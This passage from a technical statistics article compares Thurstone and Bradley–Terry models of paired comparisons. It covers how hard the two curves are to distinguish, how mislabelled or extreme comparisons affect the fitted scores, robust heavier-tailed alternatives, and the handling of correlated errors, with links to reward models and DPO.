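| | Near-even set | Lopsided set |
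|---|---|---|
| A over B, and B over C: true share | 59.87% | 93.3% |
| Same pairs: best Bradley–Terry fit | 59.92% | 93.6% |
| A over C: true share | 69.15% | 99.87% |
| Same pair: best Bradley–Terry fit | 69.09% | 99.54% |
| Expected log-likelihood difference per comparison | 0.0000006 | 0.0006 |
| Comparisons for an expected lead of 3 | about 5 million | about 5,000 |

A lead of 3 means that the observed choices are about 20 times as probable under the true model as under the fitted one. The actual lead varies a good deal around its expected value, so telling the models apart reliably would take more comparisons than the last row gives. In the near-even set, the fitted shares are within 0.06 points of the true ones, and practically no data set is large enough to show such a small difference. In the lopsided set, about 90% of the evidence comes from the comparisons of A with C, although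 they are only a third of the total.

Pairs can also be too lopsided to be useful for telling the curves apart. In 1,000 comparisons of options three units apart, the expected number of upsets is 1.3 under Thurstone and 6 under Bradley–Terry. At four units, the expected numbers are 0.03 and 1.1, so an analyst who sees no upsets has learned little. On the matched scale, a comparison is most informative about the curve when the options are roughly three units apart.

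These figures are consistent with a classic result from biological testing, where the same two curves describe how the share of subjects that respond to a substance rises with the dose. Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination Between Alternative Binary Response Models*, considered experiments with three dose levels, since a curve with adjustable position and steepness can fit any two points exactly. They calculated the power of a significance test, its chance of rejecting the wrong curve, first testing the logistic curve against the normal and then the normal against the logistic. They used the results to choose a dose spacing suited to telling the curves apart. Even so, they concluded that about 1,000 observations are necessary for "even modest sensitivity". In the lopsided example above, 1,000 comparisons give an expected lead of about 0.6, or odds of less than 2 to 1.

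Testing in both directions also means that an analyst may reject neither curve. An alternative is to rank the two models by fit. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) summarises a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi of five criteria for choosing between them. None of the five worked well when the data were balanced, with about as many ones as zeros. With unbalanced data, only the Akaike information criterion and the deviance information criterion worked, and they still needed samples of at least 1,000 observations. The Akaike criterion applies the same complexity penalty to models with the same number of free scores, so here it picks the one with the higher likelihood.

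Balance has no direct counterpart in paired comparisons, because whether a result counts as a one or a zero depends on which option the analyst lists first, and swapping the two changes nothing since both curves are symmetric. Presumably the part that carries over is that unbalanced data tend to contain more probabilities close to 0 or 1. Zorn quotes the same condition from a 1984 textbook by Aldrich and Nelson, that estimates from the two models differ noticeably only when many observations have extreme probabilities.

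Ordinary slips make the two curves even harder to tell apart. Suppose a judge follows Thurstone's model but presses the wrong button once in 200 comparisons. For options three units apart, this judge produces upsets 0.63% of the time, almost the same as the 0.60% for a Bradley–Terry judge who never slips. At four units, the rates are 0.50% for the first judge and 0.11% for the second, so distinguishing them requires lopsided pairs at more than one distance.

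### Fits to real data

Bradley's taste test, in which no pair was more lopsided than 81 to 19, shows what to expect from an ordinary data set. Fitting Thurstone's model to it by maximum likelihood gives scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.17 for versions 2, 3 and 4, with version 1 at zero. The corresponding Bradley–Terry scores are larger by factors of between 1.65 and 1.7. The fitted shares are nearly the same:

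| Pair | Observed | Thurstone fit | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 80.0% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| 3 over 1 | 72.2% | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| 4 over 1 | 59.6% | 56.6% | 57.0% |
| 2 over 3 | 73.0% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| 2 over 4 | 81.0% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| 3 over 4 | none | 61.3% | 61.6% |

Bradley–Terry's log-likelihood is 0.15 higher, so the judgements are about 1.17 times as probable under it, a difference too small to justify preferring either model. The two fits are much closer to each other than to the observed shares, and they make practically the same prediction for the pair that nobody tasted.

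Counting how often each model picks the right winner is even less sensitive to the choice of curve. Both curves equal one half at a score difference of zero, so both predict a win for the option with the higher score. Gündüz and Fokoué prove from this that probit and logit classifiers always agree. Their proof uses the same underlying score in both curves, up to a change of unit, but models fitted separately can weight the inputs differently. In their example, predicting diabetes from seven measurements, six of the probit coefficients were between 0.52 and 0.61 times the logit ones, while the seventh was 0.91 times as large, probably because of an extreme outlier. They also report that differences in performance begin to appear when there are many input variables, as in a set of emails with 57 features. A reward model computes its score from far more features, so its ordering of answers could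 in principle depend on the curve even though the prediction rule is the same.

Statisticians have also placed the two models in a single family, which allows a more general test. In the scoring race that leads to Bradley–Terry, players score at random at constant rates, and the first to score wins. Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, makes the winner the first to reach r points. The time a player needs for r points has a gamma distribution with shape r, and the player with the shorter time wins. As r grows, luck on single points averages out, and for fixed rates the better player becomes almost certain to win. Plotted against the difference in the logarithms of the rates, the win probability therefore approaches a step. On this scale, the random part of the comparison has a standard deviation of about √(2/r) for large r. If the difference is measured in units of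 that standard deviation, the curve approaches Thurstone's instead.

The members in between have intermediate tails. For an upset, the underdog must win r points out of at most 2r − 1. If its chance of winning each point is small, about exp(−d), the probability of an upset is roughly a constant times exp(−rd). This tail is still exponential, as in Bradley–Terry, and only the limit has the quadratic exponent of the normal distribution.

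The choice of curve makes little difference in ordinary play, as a race to five points illustrates. If A wins 60% of points against B, B wins 60% against C, and A wins 69.2% against C, then A beats B in 73.3% of games, B beats C equally often, and A beats C in 89.1%. From the two 73.3% results alone, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C in 88.3% of games, and Thurstone predicts 89.4%. Thurstone is closer, as one would expect for a game that adds up many small chances, but both predictions are within one percentage point of the true rate.

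Games of this sort are useful test cases because their true winning probabilities are known. In a real league, an analyst sees only wins and losses and has to estimate the strengths from those same results. In *Prediction Accuracy of Linear Models for Paired Comparisons in Sports*, Chan (2011) constructed three simple theoretical games that mimic real sports and have explicit formulas for the chance of winning. He represented each game by a Bradley–Terry and by a Thurstone model and compared their predictions with the exact probabilities. Such tests measure a curve's error directly, although the outcome depends on the game's rules.

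Stern asked this question in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), two years after introducing the gamma family. "Linear" means that the probability of a win depends only on a difference in scores. Hamilton and colleagues cite this paper, along with Chambers and Cox, for the observation that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The calculations above suggest the same for the kind of data that leagues and taste panels collect.

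Psychologists who measure attitudes had already come to treat the curves as interchangeable. Andrich discusses a 1978 study in which Wainer, Fairbank and Hough scaled the same items twice, once from paired comparisons and once from people's direct responses to each item. The two sets of scale values were equivalent after an adjustment of origin and unit. Andrich describes the paired-comparison analysis as Thurstone's Case V, while the passage he quotes from the study calls it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, but his argument doesn't depend on which model was used. The result is good evidence that the two ways of collecting data measure the same thing, but poor evidence for choosing between the curves, because the scale values could agree equally well under either.

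The mathematician William Feller had made a similar complaint about the logistic curve as a model of growth. In a passage that Gündüz and Fokoué quote, he recalls a huge literature that used long tables and statistical tests to support the curve as a law of growth for populations, bacteria and railways. He wrote that normal and even Cauchy curves fitted the same material as well or better. The Cauchy distribution has far heavier tails than the normal or the logistic, so if data cannot rule it out, a good fit is very weak evidence about how often rare events occur.

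### Pairs outside the data

Many ways of collecting comparisons avoid the unevenly matched pairs that would help tell the two curves apart. Chess tournaments often match players with similar results. A developer who draws both answers to a prompt from the same language model will often get two answers of similar quality. Methods that choose pairs for their information about the scores also tend to favour close ones, since a comparison with a predictable result seems a waste of an annotator's time. Because most answers in reward-model data appear only once, the triangles used in the calculation with A, B and C are mostly missing. Without them, the curve can be inferred only by relying on the assumptions about similar answers that are built into the network.

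The difference between the curves matters little if the model only has to predict choices between pairs like those it was trained on. But a policy trained on the reward model may produce answers that score well above any in the comparisons, and those scores depend on the assumed curve. A win rate of 75% corresponds to a lead of 0.67 units under Thurstone and 0.65 matched units under Bradley–Terry, but a win rate of 99.9% corresponds to 3.1 and 4.1. Because the policy is trained on the scores, two models whose predicted win rates differ by at most a percentage point on every pair in the data can still assign quite different rewards to an answer that would almost always win.

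To measure the tail, a developer would have to collect lopsided comparisons on purpose. One way is to take a graded series of answers to the same prompt, from very good to very poor, and ask annotators to compare neighbours as well as answers two or three steps apart. The comparisons between neighbours fix the scores, and the number of upsets among the distant pairs shows how quickly the curve approaches 100%. Several thousand such comparisons would be a reasonable start. Some should be repeated with the same annotators to estimate how many of the upsets are slips.

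## What does one surprising label do to each model?

Pairs with a large gap in scores help to distinguish the two models, but a single label can also do the most damage there. Suppose the fitted scores put answer A four probit units ahead of answer B, and an annotator picks B. The annotator may really have preferred B that day, or may have pressed the wrong button. If annotators make such slips once in 200 comparisons and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, about 82% of the labels that contradict a four-unit lead are slips, compared with 99% if they otherwise follow Thurstone's model. At a lead of one unit, fewer than 3% are slips under either model.

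Standard fits make no allowance for slips. The scores and the error terms must account for every label, so a fit can make a surprising label more probable only by moving the scores. The less probable a model makes genuine upsets, the further one surprising label moves the scores.

### The loss and its gradient

Each label adds −log F(m) to the loss, where F is the choice curve and m is the margin. The margin is negative when the label contradicts the scores. The slope of this term is −F′(m)/F(m). The label's pull is the size of that slope, F′(m)/F(m), which measures how strongly the label pushes the margin upwards during fitting.

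For the logistic curve F′ = F(1 − F), so the pull is

1 − σ(m) = σ(−m)

In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin m is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator did not choose, so it can never exceed one. When the label strongly contradicts the model's prediction, m is very negative and the loss log(1 + exp(−m)) is almost exactly the straight line −m.

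For the normal curve, the pull is φ(m)/Φ(m). At a contradicted margin m = −z, it equals φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), the inverse Mills ratio. For large z, 1 − Φ(z) is roughly φ(z)/z, so the pull is roughly z and grows without limit. The loss is roughly z²/2 + log(z√(2π)), so it grows quadratically. The inverse Mills ratio is also the average value of a standard normal variable, given that the variable exceeds z, so the pull is the average error needed to explain the label.

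To compare the two models on the matched scale, let one probit unit equal 1.7 logits and express both pulls per logit:

| Margin (probit units) | Thurstone loss | Bradley–Terry loss | Thurstone pull | Bradley–Terry pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| −3 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
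| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0061 | 0.0026 | 0.0061 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0011 | 0.00008 | 0.0011 |

A label that contradicts a lead of one unit has nearly the same effect in both models. When the lead is four units (6.8 logits), the effect is two and a half times as strong in the Thurstone model as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The pull is only the label's initial effect on the scores, which stop moving once the other labels balance it. To see where they end up, suppose there are four answers, A to D, ordered from best to worst. People compare A with B, B with C and C with D 100 times each, and the better answer wins 93 times in each pair. Both models fit these results perfectly, with A ahead of D by 4.4 probit units under Thurstone and 7.8 logits under Bradley–Terry. Then one person compares A with D and picks D.

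After refitting, Bradley–Terry gives the better answer in each neighbouring pair a 92.0% chance of winning, and Thurstone gives it 90.9%. In Bradley–Terry, each answer's expected wins must equal its actual wins. A still has 93 wins, but now from 101 comparisons. Its fitted chance of winning the extra comparison is almost 100%, which leaves 92 expected wins against B. The surprising label therefore lowers the better answer's expected wins in each neighbouring pair by one, however long the chain is. Under Thurstone it lowers them by about two. In a chain of six answers where the worst beats the best once, it lowers them by more than three, and the better answer's fitted chance of winning falls to 89.7%.

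If the errors are normal, the larger correction from Thurstone's model is right. An upset across four units is so improbable under normal errors that it is strong evidence that A and D are closer together than the other labels suggest. But if the label was a slip, it is no evidence about the distance between A and D, and Thurstone's model produces a larger error than Bradley–Terry.

### Correctly ordered pairs

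When the label agrees with a large margin, the order reverses and Bradley–Terry pulls harder than Thurstone. The Bradley–Terry pull shrinks like exp(−d), where d is the margin in logits, while the Thurstone pull shrinks faster, like the normal density. At a margin of three units, the Bradley–Terry pull is more than twice as strong as the Thurstone pull, and at four units it is 14 times as strong.

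This determines how far apart training pushes the scores. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) treats training on a pair as effectively over once the pair's pull drops below some tolerance τ. With the DPO constant β set to 1, the logistic margin stops growing at log(1/τ − 1) logits. Under the same rule, the Thurstone margin stops at roughly √(2 log(1/τ)) probit units, which grows much more slowly as the tolerance shrinks. If training stops at a pull of one in a thousand, the margins on the matched scale are 3.3 units for Thurstone and 4.1 for Bradley–Terry. At one in a million, they are 5.0 and 8.1.

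The difference matters most for separable data, where some set of scores puts every pair in the labelled order and neither model has a finite best fit. The trained scores then depend on when training stops, and they are usually less spread out under Thurstone. A single contradicting label can make the scores finite. If A beats B 50 times out of 50, A's lead is infinite in both models. After one loss, A's lead is 3.9 logits under Bradley–Terry and 2.1 probit units, or 3.5 logits, under Thurstone.

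For a large network without regularisation, the data are often separable even when some labels are wrong, because most answers appear in only one comparison and the network can memorise each wrong label individually. A wrong label has a strong effect on the updates only until the network has memorised it. Wrong labels make up a larger share of the early updates under Thurstone, so the network probably memorises them sooner. Once every label agrees with its margin, the Thurstone network changes little, while the Bradley–Terry network keeps widening the margins.

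With regularisation, some labels stay contradicted and keep pulling in the finished model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features with weights w, and the loss includes a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. At the best fit,

λw = sum over labels of pull × (features of chosen answer − features of rejected answer)

Each label thus contributes to the weights in proportion to its pull. Under Bradley–Terry, a label can contribute at most its full feature difference divided by λ. Under Thurstone, the contribution has no upper limit, and a strongly contradicted label can count as much as several ordinary ones. Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty, since it also leaves some labels contradicted.

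### Extreme inputs

Bradley–Terry is only partly robust to mislabelled pairs. Its pull is at most one, but the formula for the weights multiplies that pull by the feature difference, which can be large. Suppose one feature is length, most pairs differ by about 100 words, and one mislabelled pair differs by 5,000. That pair can affect the weight on length as much as 50 ordinary mislabelled pairs. Under Thurstone its effect can be even larger, because the larger difference in length also increases the contradicted margin, and the pull keeps growing with that margin.

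Liu (2002), in *Robit Regression*, calculated the influence of one added observation in ordinary regression with a yes-or-no outcome. Influence here means the change in the estimates per unit of weight on that observation. As a mislabelled observation becomes more extreme, its influence grows in proportion to the size of the input in the logit model and to the square of that size in the probit model. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, found that extreme inputs as well as misclassified responses can distort a logistic fit.

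Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression*, proved that if the original data have a finite best fit, no number of added outliers can make the slopes infinite, although an extreme outlier can do this in ordinary linear regression. However, two well-placed outliers per slope can push all the slopes as close to zero as one likes. Their argument covers both the logistic and the normal curve. The harmful outliers have an extreme input and a wrong label, whereas an extreme input with the right label has almost no effect because its pull is close to zero.

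The slopes collapse because setting every weight to zero is always an option. Each label then adds log 2 to the loss, for a total of 27.7 over 40 labels. The best fit cannot have a higher loss than that, so under Bradley–Terry it cannot contradict any single label by more than 27.7 logits. Under Thurstone the limit is only about 7 probit units, or 12 logits, because the loss grows quadratically. If a mislabelled pair has an extreme enough input, the fit can stay within the limit only by shrinking the weight on that input.

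Croux and colleagues demonstrated the collapse on a classic data set of 39 observations relating the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin to the volume and rate of breathing. The logistic slopes were 5.22 and 4.63. When they added one mislabelled point and moved it further and further out, both slopes went to zero and the share of correct classifications came close to 50%, no better than guessing. *Robust estimation for ordinal regression* (Croux, Haesbroeck and Ruwet, 2011) extended the analysis to outcomes with several ordered categories. In an example with 50 observations and three categories, one added point raised the misclassification rate from 28% to about 66%, again close to guessing. The paper also showed that, with either curve, a point's influence on the slope can grow without limit as its input becomes more extreme.

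A penalty on the weights does not necessarily help. The lasso, for example, penalises the absolute size of each weight and sets small weights to zero. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) adds 999 irrelevant inputs to a logistic regression with outliers and shows that the lasso can miss the input that matters, because the outliers have already shrunk its weight.

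How much of this applies to paired comparisons depends on the inputs. On a leaderboard with one score per model, the feature difference is always +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, so no input is extreme. In a reward model, the features come from the network's internal state, which language models usually rescale before the last layer. This rescaling limits the feature difference at that layer, but it doesn't guarantee a similar limit for earlier layers, whose parameters can respond very differently to different pairs.

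### Heavier tails

Extreme margins pull hard under Thurstone because the normal tail falls so fast. A curve with a heavier tail than the logistic should therefore pull less than Bradley–Terry. Liu proposes robit regression, which uses the Student-t distribution, a bell curve whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. As ν grows, robit approaches probit. With ν = 7 and a suitable unit, it stays within 0.06 percentage points of the logistic curve, so the two are nearly indistinguishable except in the tails.

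One can think of a Student-t error as a normal error whose spread varies randomly between judgements. A surprising label may then come from an unusually noisy judgement, so the scores need not move as much to fit it. The tail probability falls like a power of the margin, so the pull of a strongly contradicted label is roughly ν divided by the margin. The label's influence is this pull multiplied by the input, so it stays bounded when the input grows in proportion to the margin, as Liu proved.

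The drawback is that the same tail also governs correctly ordered pairs:

| | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry | Robit, ν = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull at a margin of −4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Pull at a margin of −8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Margin at which the pull falls to one in a thousand | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Margin at which the pull falls to one in a million | 5.0 | 8.1 | 11.1 |

Margins here are in probit units, and pulls are per logit. The robit is the least sensitive to contradicted labels, but it keeps widening the margins of correctly ordered pairs the longest, so on separable data it needs a penalty or early stopping more than the other two. Its loss is also not convex, so a fit can get stuck in a suboptimal solution.

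*Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors* (2020) uses Student-t errors for choices among more than two options, on the grounds that logit and probit are not robust to outlying choices. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also describe the robit as more robust to flipped labels than logit or probit, but they cite Liu for the claim and do not test it.

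An outlier's influence can be bounded and still be large. Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022) proved in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* that, for ordered categories fitted by maximum likelihood, no curve makes an outlier's influence fall to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. Making the influence fall to zero requires changing the loss or, in either model, adding a fixed rate of random answers.

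Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) showed in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* that the influence of a flipped label is bounded under DPO's usual logistic loss but levels off above zero. Under IPO, a variant with a squared loss, the influence is unbounded and grows with the contradicted margin much as the probit's does. Their own method changes the DPO loss so that the logistic pull is multiplied by the model's probability for the observed label, raised to a power γ. With γ = 1, a label that contradicts a margin of 6.8 logits has a pull of about 0.001 instead of 1. This works well if such labels are slips, but if they are true upsets, the method discards the evidence that would correct a mistaken score.

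### Measured effects of wrong labels

A direct test would be to add wrong labels to paired comparisons and fit both curves. The closest experiments fit only the logistic curve. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 sounds and normal errors, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the results at random. They were studying which pairs to compare, and analysed all the results with Bradley–Terry. Fitting Thurstone's model to the same simulations would show how much the choice of curve matters.

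Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how wrong labels affect a logistic fit in simulations where the score was a weighted sum of features. With correct labels, the error in the estimated weights averaged 16% of the length of the true weight vector. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, it rose to 63%. Part of this error was shrinkage, as the breakdown results would suggest. Correcting the loss for the known flip rate reduced the error to 41% but didn't improve the direction of the weights, which stayed about 22 degrees from the truth, compared with 9 degrees when the labels were correct.

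In another simulation, they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, but only on pairs at least 3.5 logits apart. The error in direction rose from 4.5 to 8.6 degrees, and correcting for the overall flip rate hardly helped. Discarding the most suspicious labels reduced the error to 5.4 degrees. These flips contradict margins of two probit units or more, where a surprising label clearly pulls harder on the Thurstone model than on Bradley–Terry, so a probit fit would presumably have done worse. Flips on close pairs should affect both models about equally.

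Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, using ordinary DPO, which again has a logistic loss. The model's win rate against one trained on the original labels was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

Even correct labels can have a large effect when two scores are close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes with the most influence on Bradley–Terry leaderboards, removed them and refitted the scores. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model. No vote there has an extreme input or a pull above one, but the leading models were almost level, so a few votes could decide their order.

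## How does each model treat errors that are correlated?

The calculations so far treat the errors of the two options in a pair as independent, and each judgement as independent of every other. Neither assumption is very realistic. Two answers in the same dry style tend to please and annoy the same readers, so their errors are correlated. An annotator who dislikes that style will also dislike it in every pair, so the results of separate comparisons are correlated too. Correlation within a pair changes what a given win rate implies about the scores, while correlation across pairs mainly changes how precisely a given number of judgements can estimate them.

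### Correlation within a pair

Let the errors of options i and j have standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ and correlation ρ. With normal errors, the choice probability is still Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/d), but now

d² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ

A positive correlation makes d smaller, because whatever the two errors have in common drops out of the comparison. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and option i leads by 0.5:

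| Correlation ρ | d | Chance that i wins | Lead an analyst infers by assuming ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 61% | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 64% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 79% | 1.12 |

No number of comparisons between these two options can distinguish a lead of 0.5 with a correlation of 0.8 from a lead of 1.12 with no correlation.

Since d is always positive, the option with the higher true score wins most comparisons in any pair, whatever the correlation. But correlation can still reverse the order of the fitted scores when several pairs are involved. Suppose B and C are two drafts of the same answer, with errors correlated at 0.9, while A is a different answer whose error is unrelated to theirs. All standard deviations are 1, and the true scores are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Then A beats B in 52.8% of comparisons, A beats C in 66.4% and B beats C in 86.8%. If each pair meets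 100 times, A gets about 119 wins and B about 134. Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins when all pairs meet equally often, so it puts B first, even though A has the higher true score and wins most of their direct comparisons. Thurstone's model with independent errors also puts B first. In both models, B's fitted score is high because B so reliably beats C, a very similar answer.

The win rates in this example don't fit independent errors of equal spread. With such errors, both models imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C is at least the larger of those two rates. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) calls this strong stochastic transitivity. Here A beats C only 66% of the time, well below 87%. Correlated normal errors guarantee only that A's win rate against C is at least the smaller of the two rates, so C still cannot usually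 beat A, whatever the correlations. This weaker guarantee holds because the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, which means that d for A and C is at most d for A and B plus d for B and C.

### Thurstone's five cases

Thurstone included the correlation in his law from the start. Write x for the standard normal value that matches the observed win share, such as 0.84 for the 80% in Bradley's taste test. The law sets the score difference equal to x times d, and his five cases differ in what they assume about d:

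| Case | Assumptions | d |
|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges each pair many times | √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ) |
| II | Many people judge each pair once | same as Case I |
| III | The correlation is zero | √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) |
| IV | Also, the standard deviations are similar | about 0.707(σᵢ + σⱼ) |
| V | Also, the standard deviations are equal | 1.414σ |

Even Case I needs a further assumption. If every pair could have its own correlation, each observed win share would add an unknown, and there would always be more unknowns than equations. Thurstone therefore assumed the same correlation for every pair. With n options, that leaves 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 scores, n − 1 standard deviations and the correlation. The n(n − 1)/2 win shares outnumber these unknowns only if there are at least five options, and five options give ten win shares and nine unknowns.

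Case IV saves labour because its equations are linear. The approximation is good. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, it gives d = 1.77 instead of 1.80. Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful in practice and warned against assuming Case V without an experimental test, but later researchers mostly used Case V.

Thurstone justified a correlation of zero by considering two opposing effects. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples of handwriting, which makes the correlation positive. But a fine sample can make the one next to it look worse, and this contrast makes the correlation negative. He thought contrast was strong for simple stimuli such as weights and shades of grey, but slight for complex ones such as handwriting.

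Mosteller showed that Case V allows correlated errors if every pair has the same correlation. If all standard deviations are σ and all correlations are ρ, the difference between any two items has the same variance, d² = 2σ²(1 − ρ). The analyst has to choose a unit anyway, and choosing d removes both σ and ρ from the problem. Equal correlations are therefore indistinguishable from zero correlations, and the method of calculation stays the same. Mosteller found this a great relief, because one can easily imagine attitude items with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but hardly a set of items with no correlations.

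In a follow-up paper, Mosteller showed that if one option has an unusual standard deviation, the usual Case V calculation misplaces that option but spaces all the others correctly. Correlations that differ between pairs, as with the two drafts above, are a bigger problem.

### One judge, many comparisons

In many experiments, every judge compares all the pairs. If a judge's error for each option stays fixed during the session, Thurstone's model implies that the judge's answers always fit a single ranking. Four options make six pairs and 64 possible patterns of answers, of which only 24 are consistent with a ranking. Maydeu-Olivares points out in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data* that the model gives the other 40 patterns a probability of exactly zero. Real judges sometimes produce such patterns, for example by preferring A to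 B, B to C and C to A.

Yoshio Takane solved this problem in 1987 by adding a separate error for each pair. In the resulting Thurstone–Takane model, a judge picks i over j if

(sᵢ + uᵢ) − (sⱼ + uⱼ) + eᵢⱼ > 0

where uᵢ is the judge's personal liking for option i, which stays the same in every comparison, and eᵢⱼ is a fresh error for this comparison only. Statisticians call the u terms random effects. They can be correlated with one another, for example if people who like one Italian restaurant tend to like another. The fresh errors are independent and let the judge be inconsistent.

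Two comparisons by the same judge are now related whenever they share an option. If the likings are uncorrelated with variance σ² and the fresh errors have variance ω², the left-hand sides for A against B and for A against C have correlation σ²/(2σ² + ω²), which is at most one half. If three options have equal scores and there are no fresh errors, a judge who has picked A over B will pick A over C with probability 2/3 rather than 1/2, because the first choice is evidence that this judge likes A.

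Ignoring this makes the fitted scores look more precise than they are. For n evenly matched options, the true standard error of a score difference is larger than the independent model implies by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 2)r)

where r is the correlation between two win-or-loss results that come from the same judge and have an option in common. For judges who rank the options consistently, r is 1/3, so with six options the standard errors should be about 1.5 times as large. This formula applies equally to Thurstone and Bradley–Terry, because near equality both models estimate the scores from win totals.

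Such models are simpler with normal errors. Each judge's comparisons depend on sums and differences of normal variables, so they are jointly normal, and only their means and covariances need to be worked out. The win rate for any single pair still follows a probit curve, with d² equal to the variance of uᵢ − uⱼ plus ω². In Bradley–Terry, if each judge follows a logistic curve but the likings vary normally between judges, the average over judges is no longer logistic and has no simple formula. Even in the normal case, the probability of a judge's whole pattern of answers is hard to compute, because it requires an integral with many dimensions.

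### What the data can identify

When judges each compare many pairs, the data show win rates and also, for example, how often the same person picks both A over B and A over C. They therefore carry information about how likings for different items vary together. Tsai and Böckenholt note in *Two-level linear paired comparison models* that researchers had only recently recognised this use of paired comparisons, although the method was old. Even a complete set of such data cannot determine all the covariances, because each comparison depends only on the difference in liking between two items.

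Cattelan gives an example with two versions of the likings for three options. In the first, the likings are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. In the second, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and the covariances are 0.125 between options 1 and 2, 0.375 between options 2 and 3, and zero between options 1 and 3. The difference between any two likings has variance 2 in both versions. For options 1 and 2 in the second version, this is 0.75 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 2. The covariances between the differences also agree, so every pattern of answers has the same probability in both versions.

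One can choose any number for each option and add it to that option's row and column of the covariance matrix without changing the model's predictions, as long as the result is still a valid covariance matrix. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, grouped covariance matrices that cannot be distinguished using rankings into classes, and described the classes that contain Case III and Case V. Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, did similar work for judges who compare all pairs. An analyst with n options must therefore impose n + 2 conventions before fitting the unrestricted model: one for the origin of the scores, one for each row of the covariance matrix and one for the unit.

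Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, looked for conventions that make the result easy to read. They set all variances to 1, so that the covariances become correlations, and require the first option's correlations with the others to add up to 1. They also show how to get from this solution to others that fit equally well. For a suitable positive constant c, one multiplies every score by √c and the variance of the fresh errors by c, and replaces each correlation ρ by

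cρ + (1 − c)

This is the same as multiplying 1 − ρ by c. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.4 if c is 1.2, and zero if c is 2. The sign of a correlation can therefore depend on the convention. But the order of the correlations is the same in all solutions with equal variances, so the data can show that people's likings for options 1 and 2 have a higher correlation than their likings for options 1 and 3.

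### Correlated errors in logit models

It would be wrong to conclude that the logit cannot handle correlation. For errors within a pair, there is even an exact counterpart to Thurstone's formula. The nested logit model, which *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* describes, sorts options into groups and lets the Gumbel errors within a group be correlated. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correlation, with 1 meaning none. For two options from the same group, the model's formula reduces to

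P(i over j) = σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/λ)

where σ( ) is the logistic function again. The error difference now has a standard deviation λ times as large as before, so the correlation must be 1 − λ². A correlation of 0.8 gives λ = 0.447. A lead of 0.5 logits then produces a win rate of 75% instead of 62%, and an analyst who assumes independence infers a lead of 1.12 logits. The overestimate is the same factor of 2.24 as in the Thurstone example. The nested logit is less flexible than a normal covariance matrix, however. It cannot represent negative correlations, and options from different groups have uncorrelated errors.

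For judges who make many comparisons, one can add normally distributed likings to the scores in a logit model, as Böckenholt did in 2001. This is a mixed logit, a logit model whose parameters vary randomly between people. McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000) that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. That includes Thurstone's model with correlated errors, for both single choices and sequences of choices by the same person.

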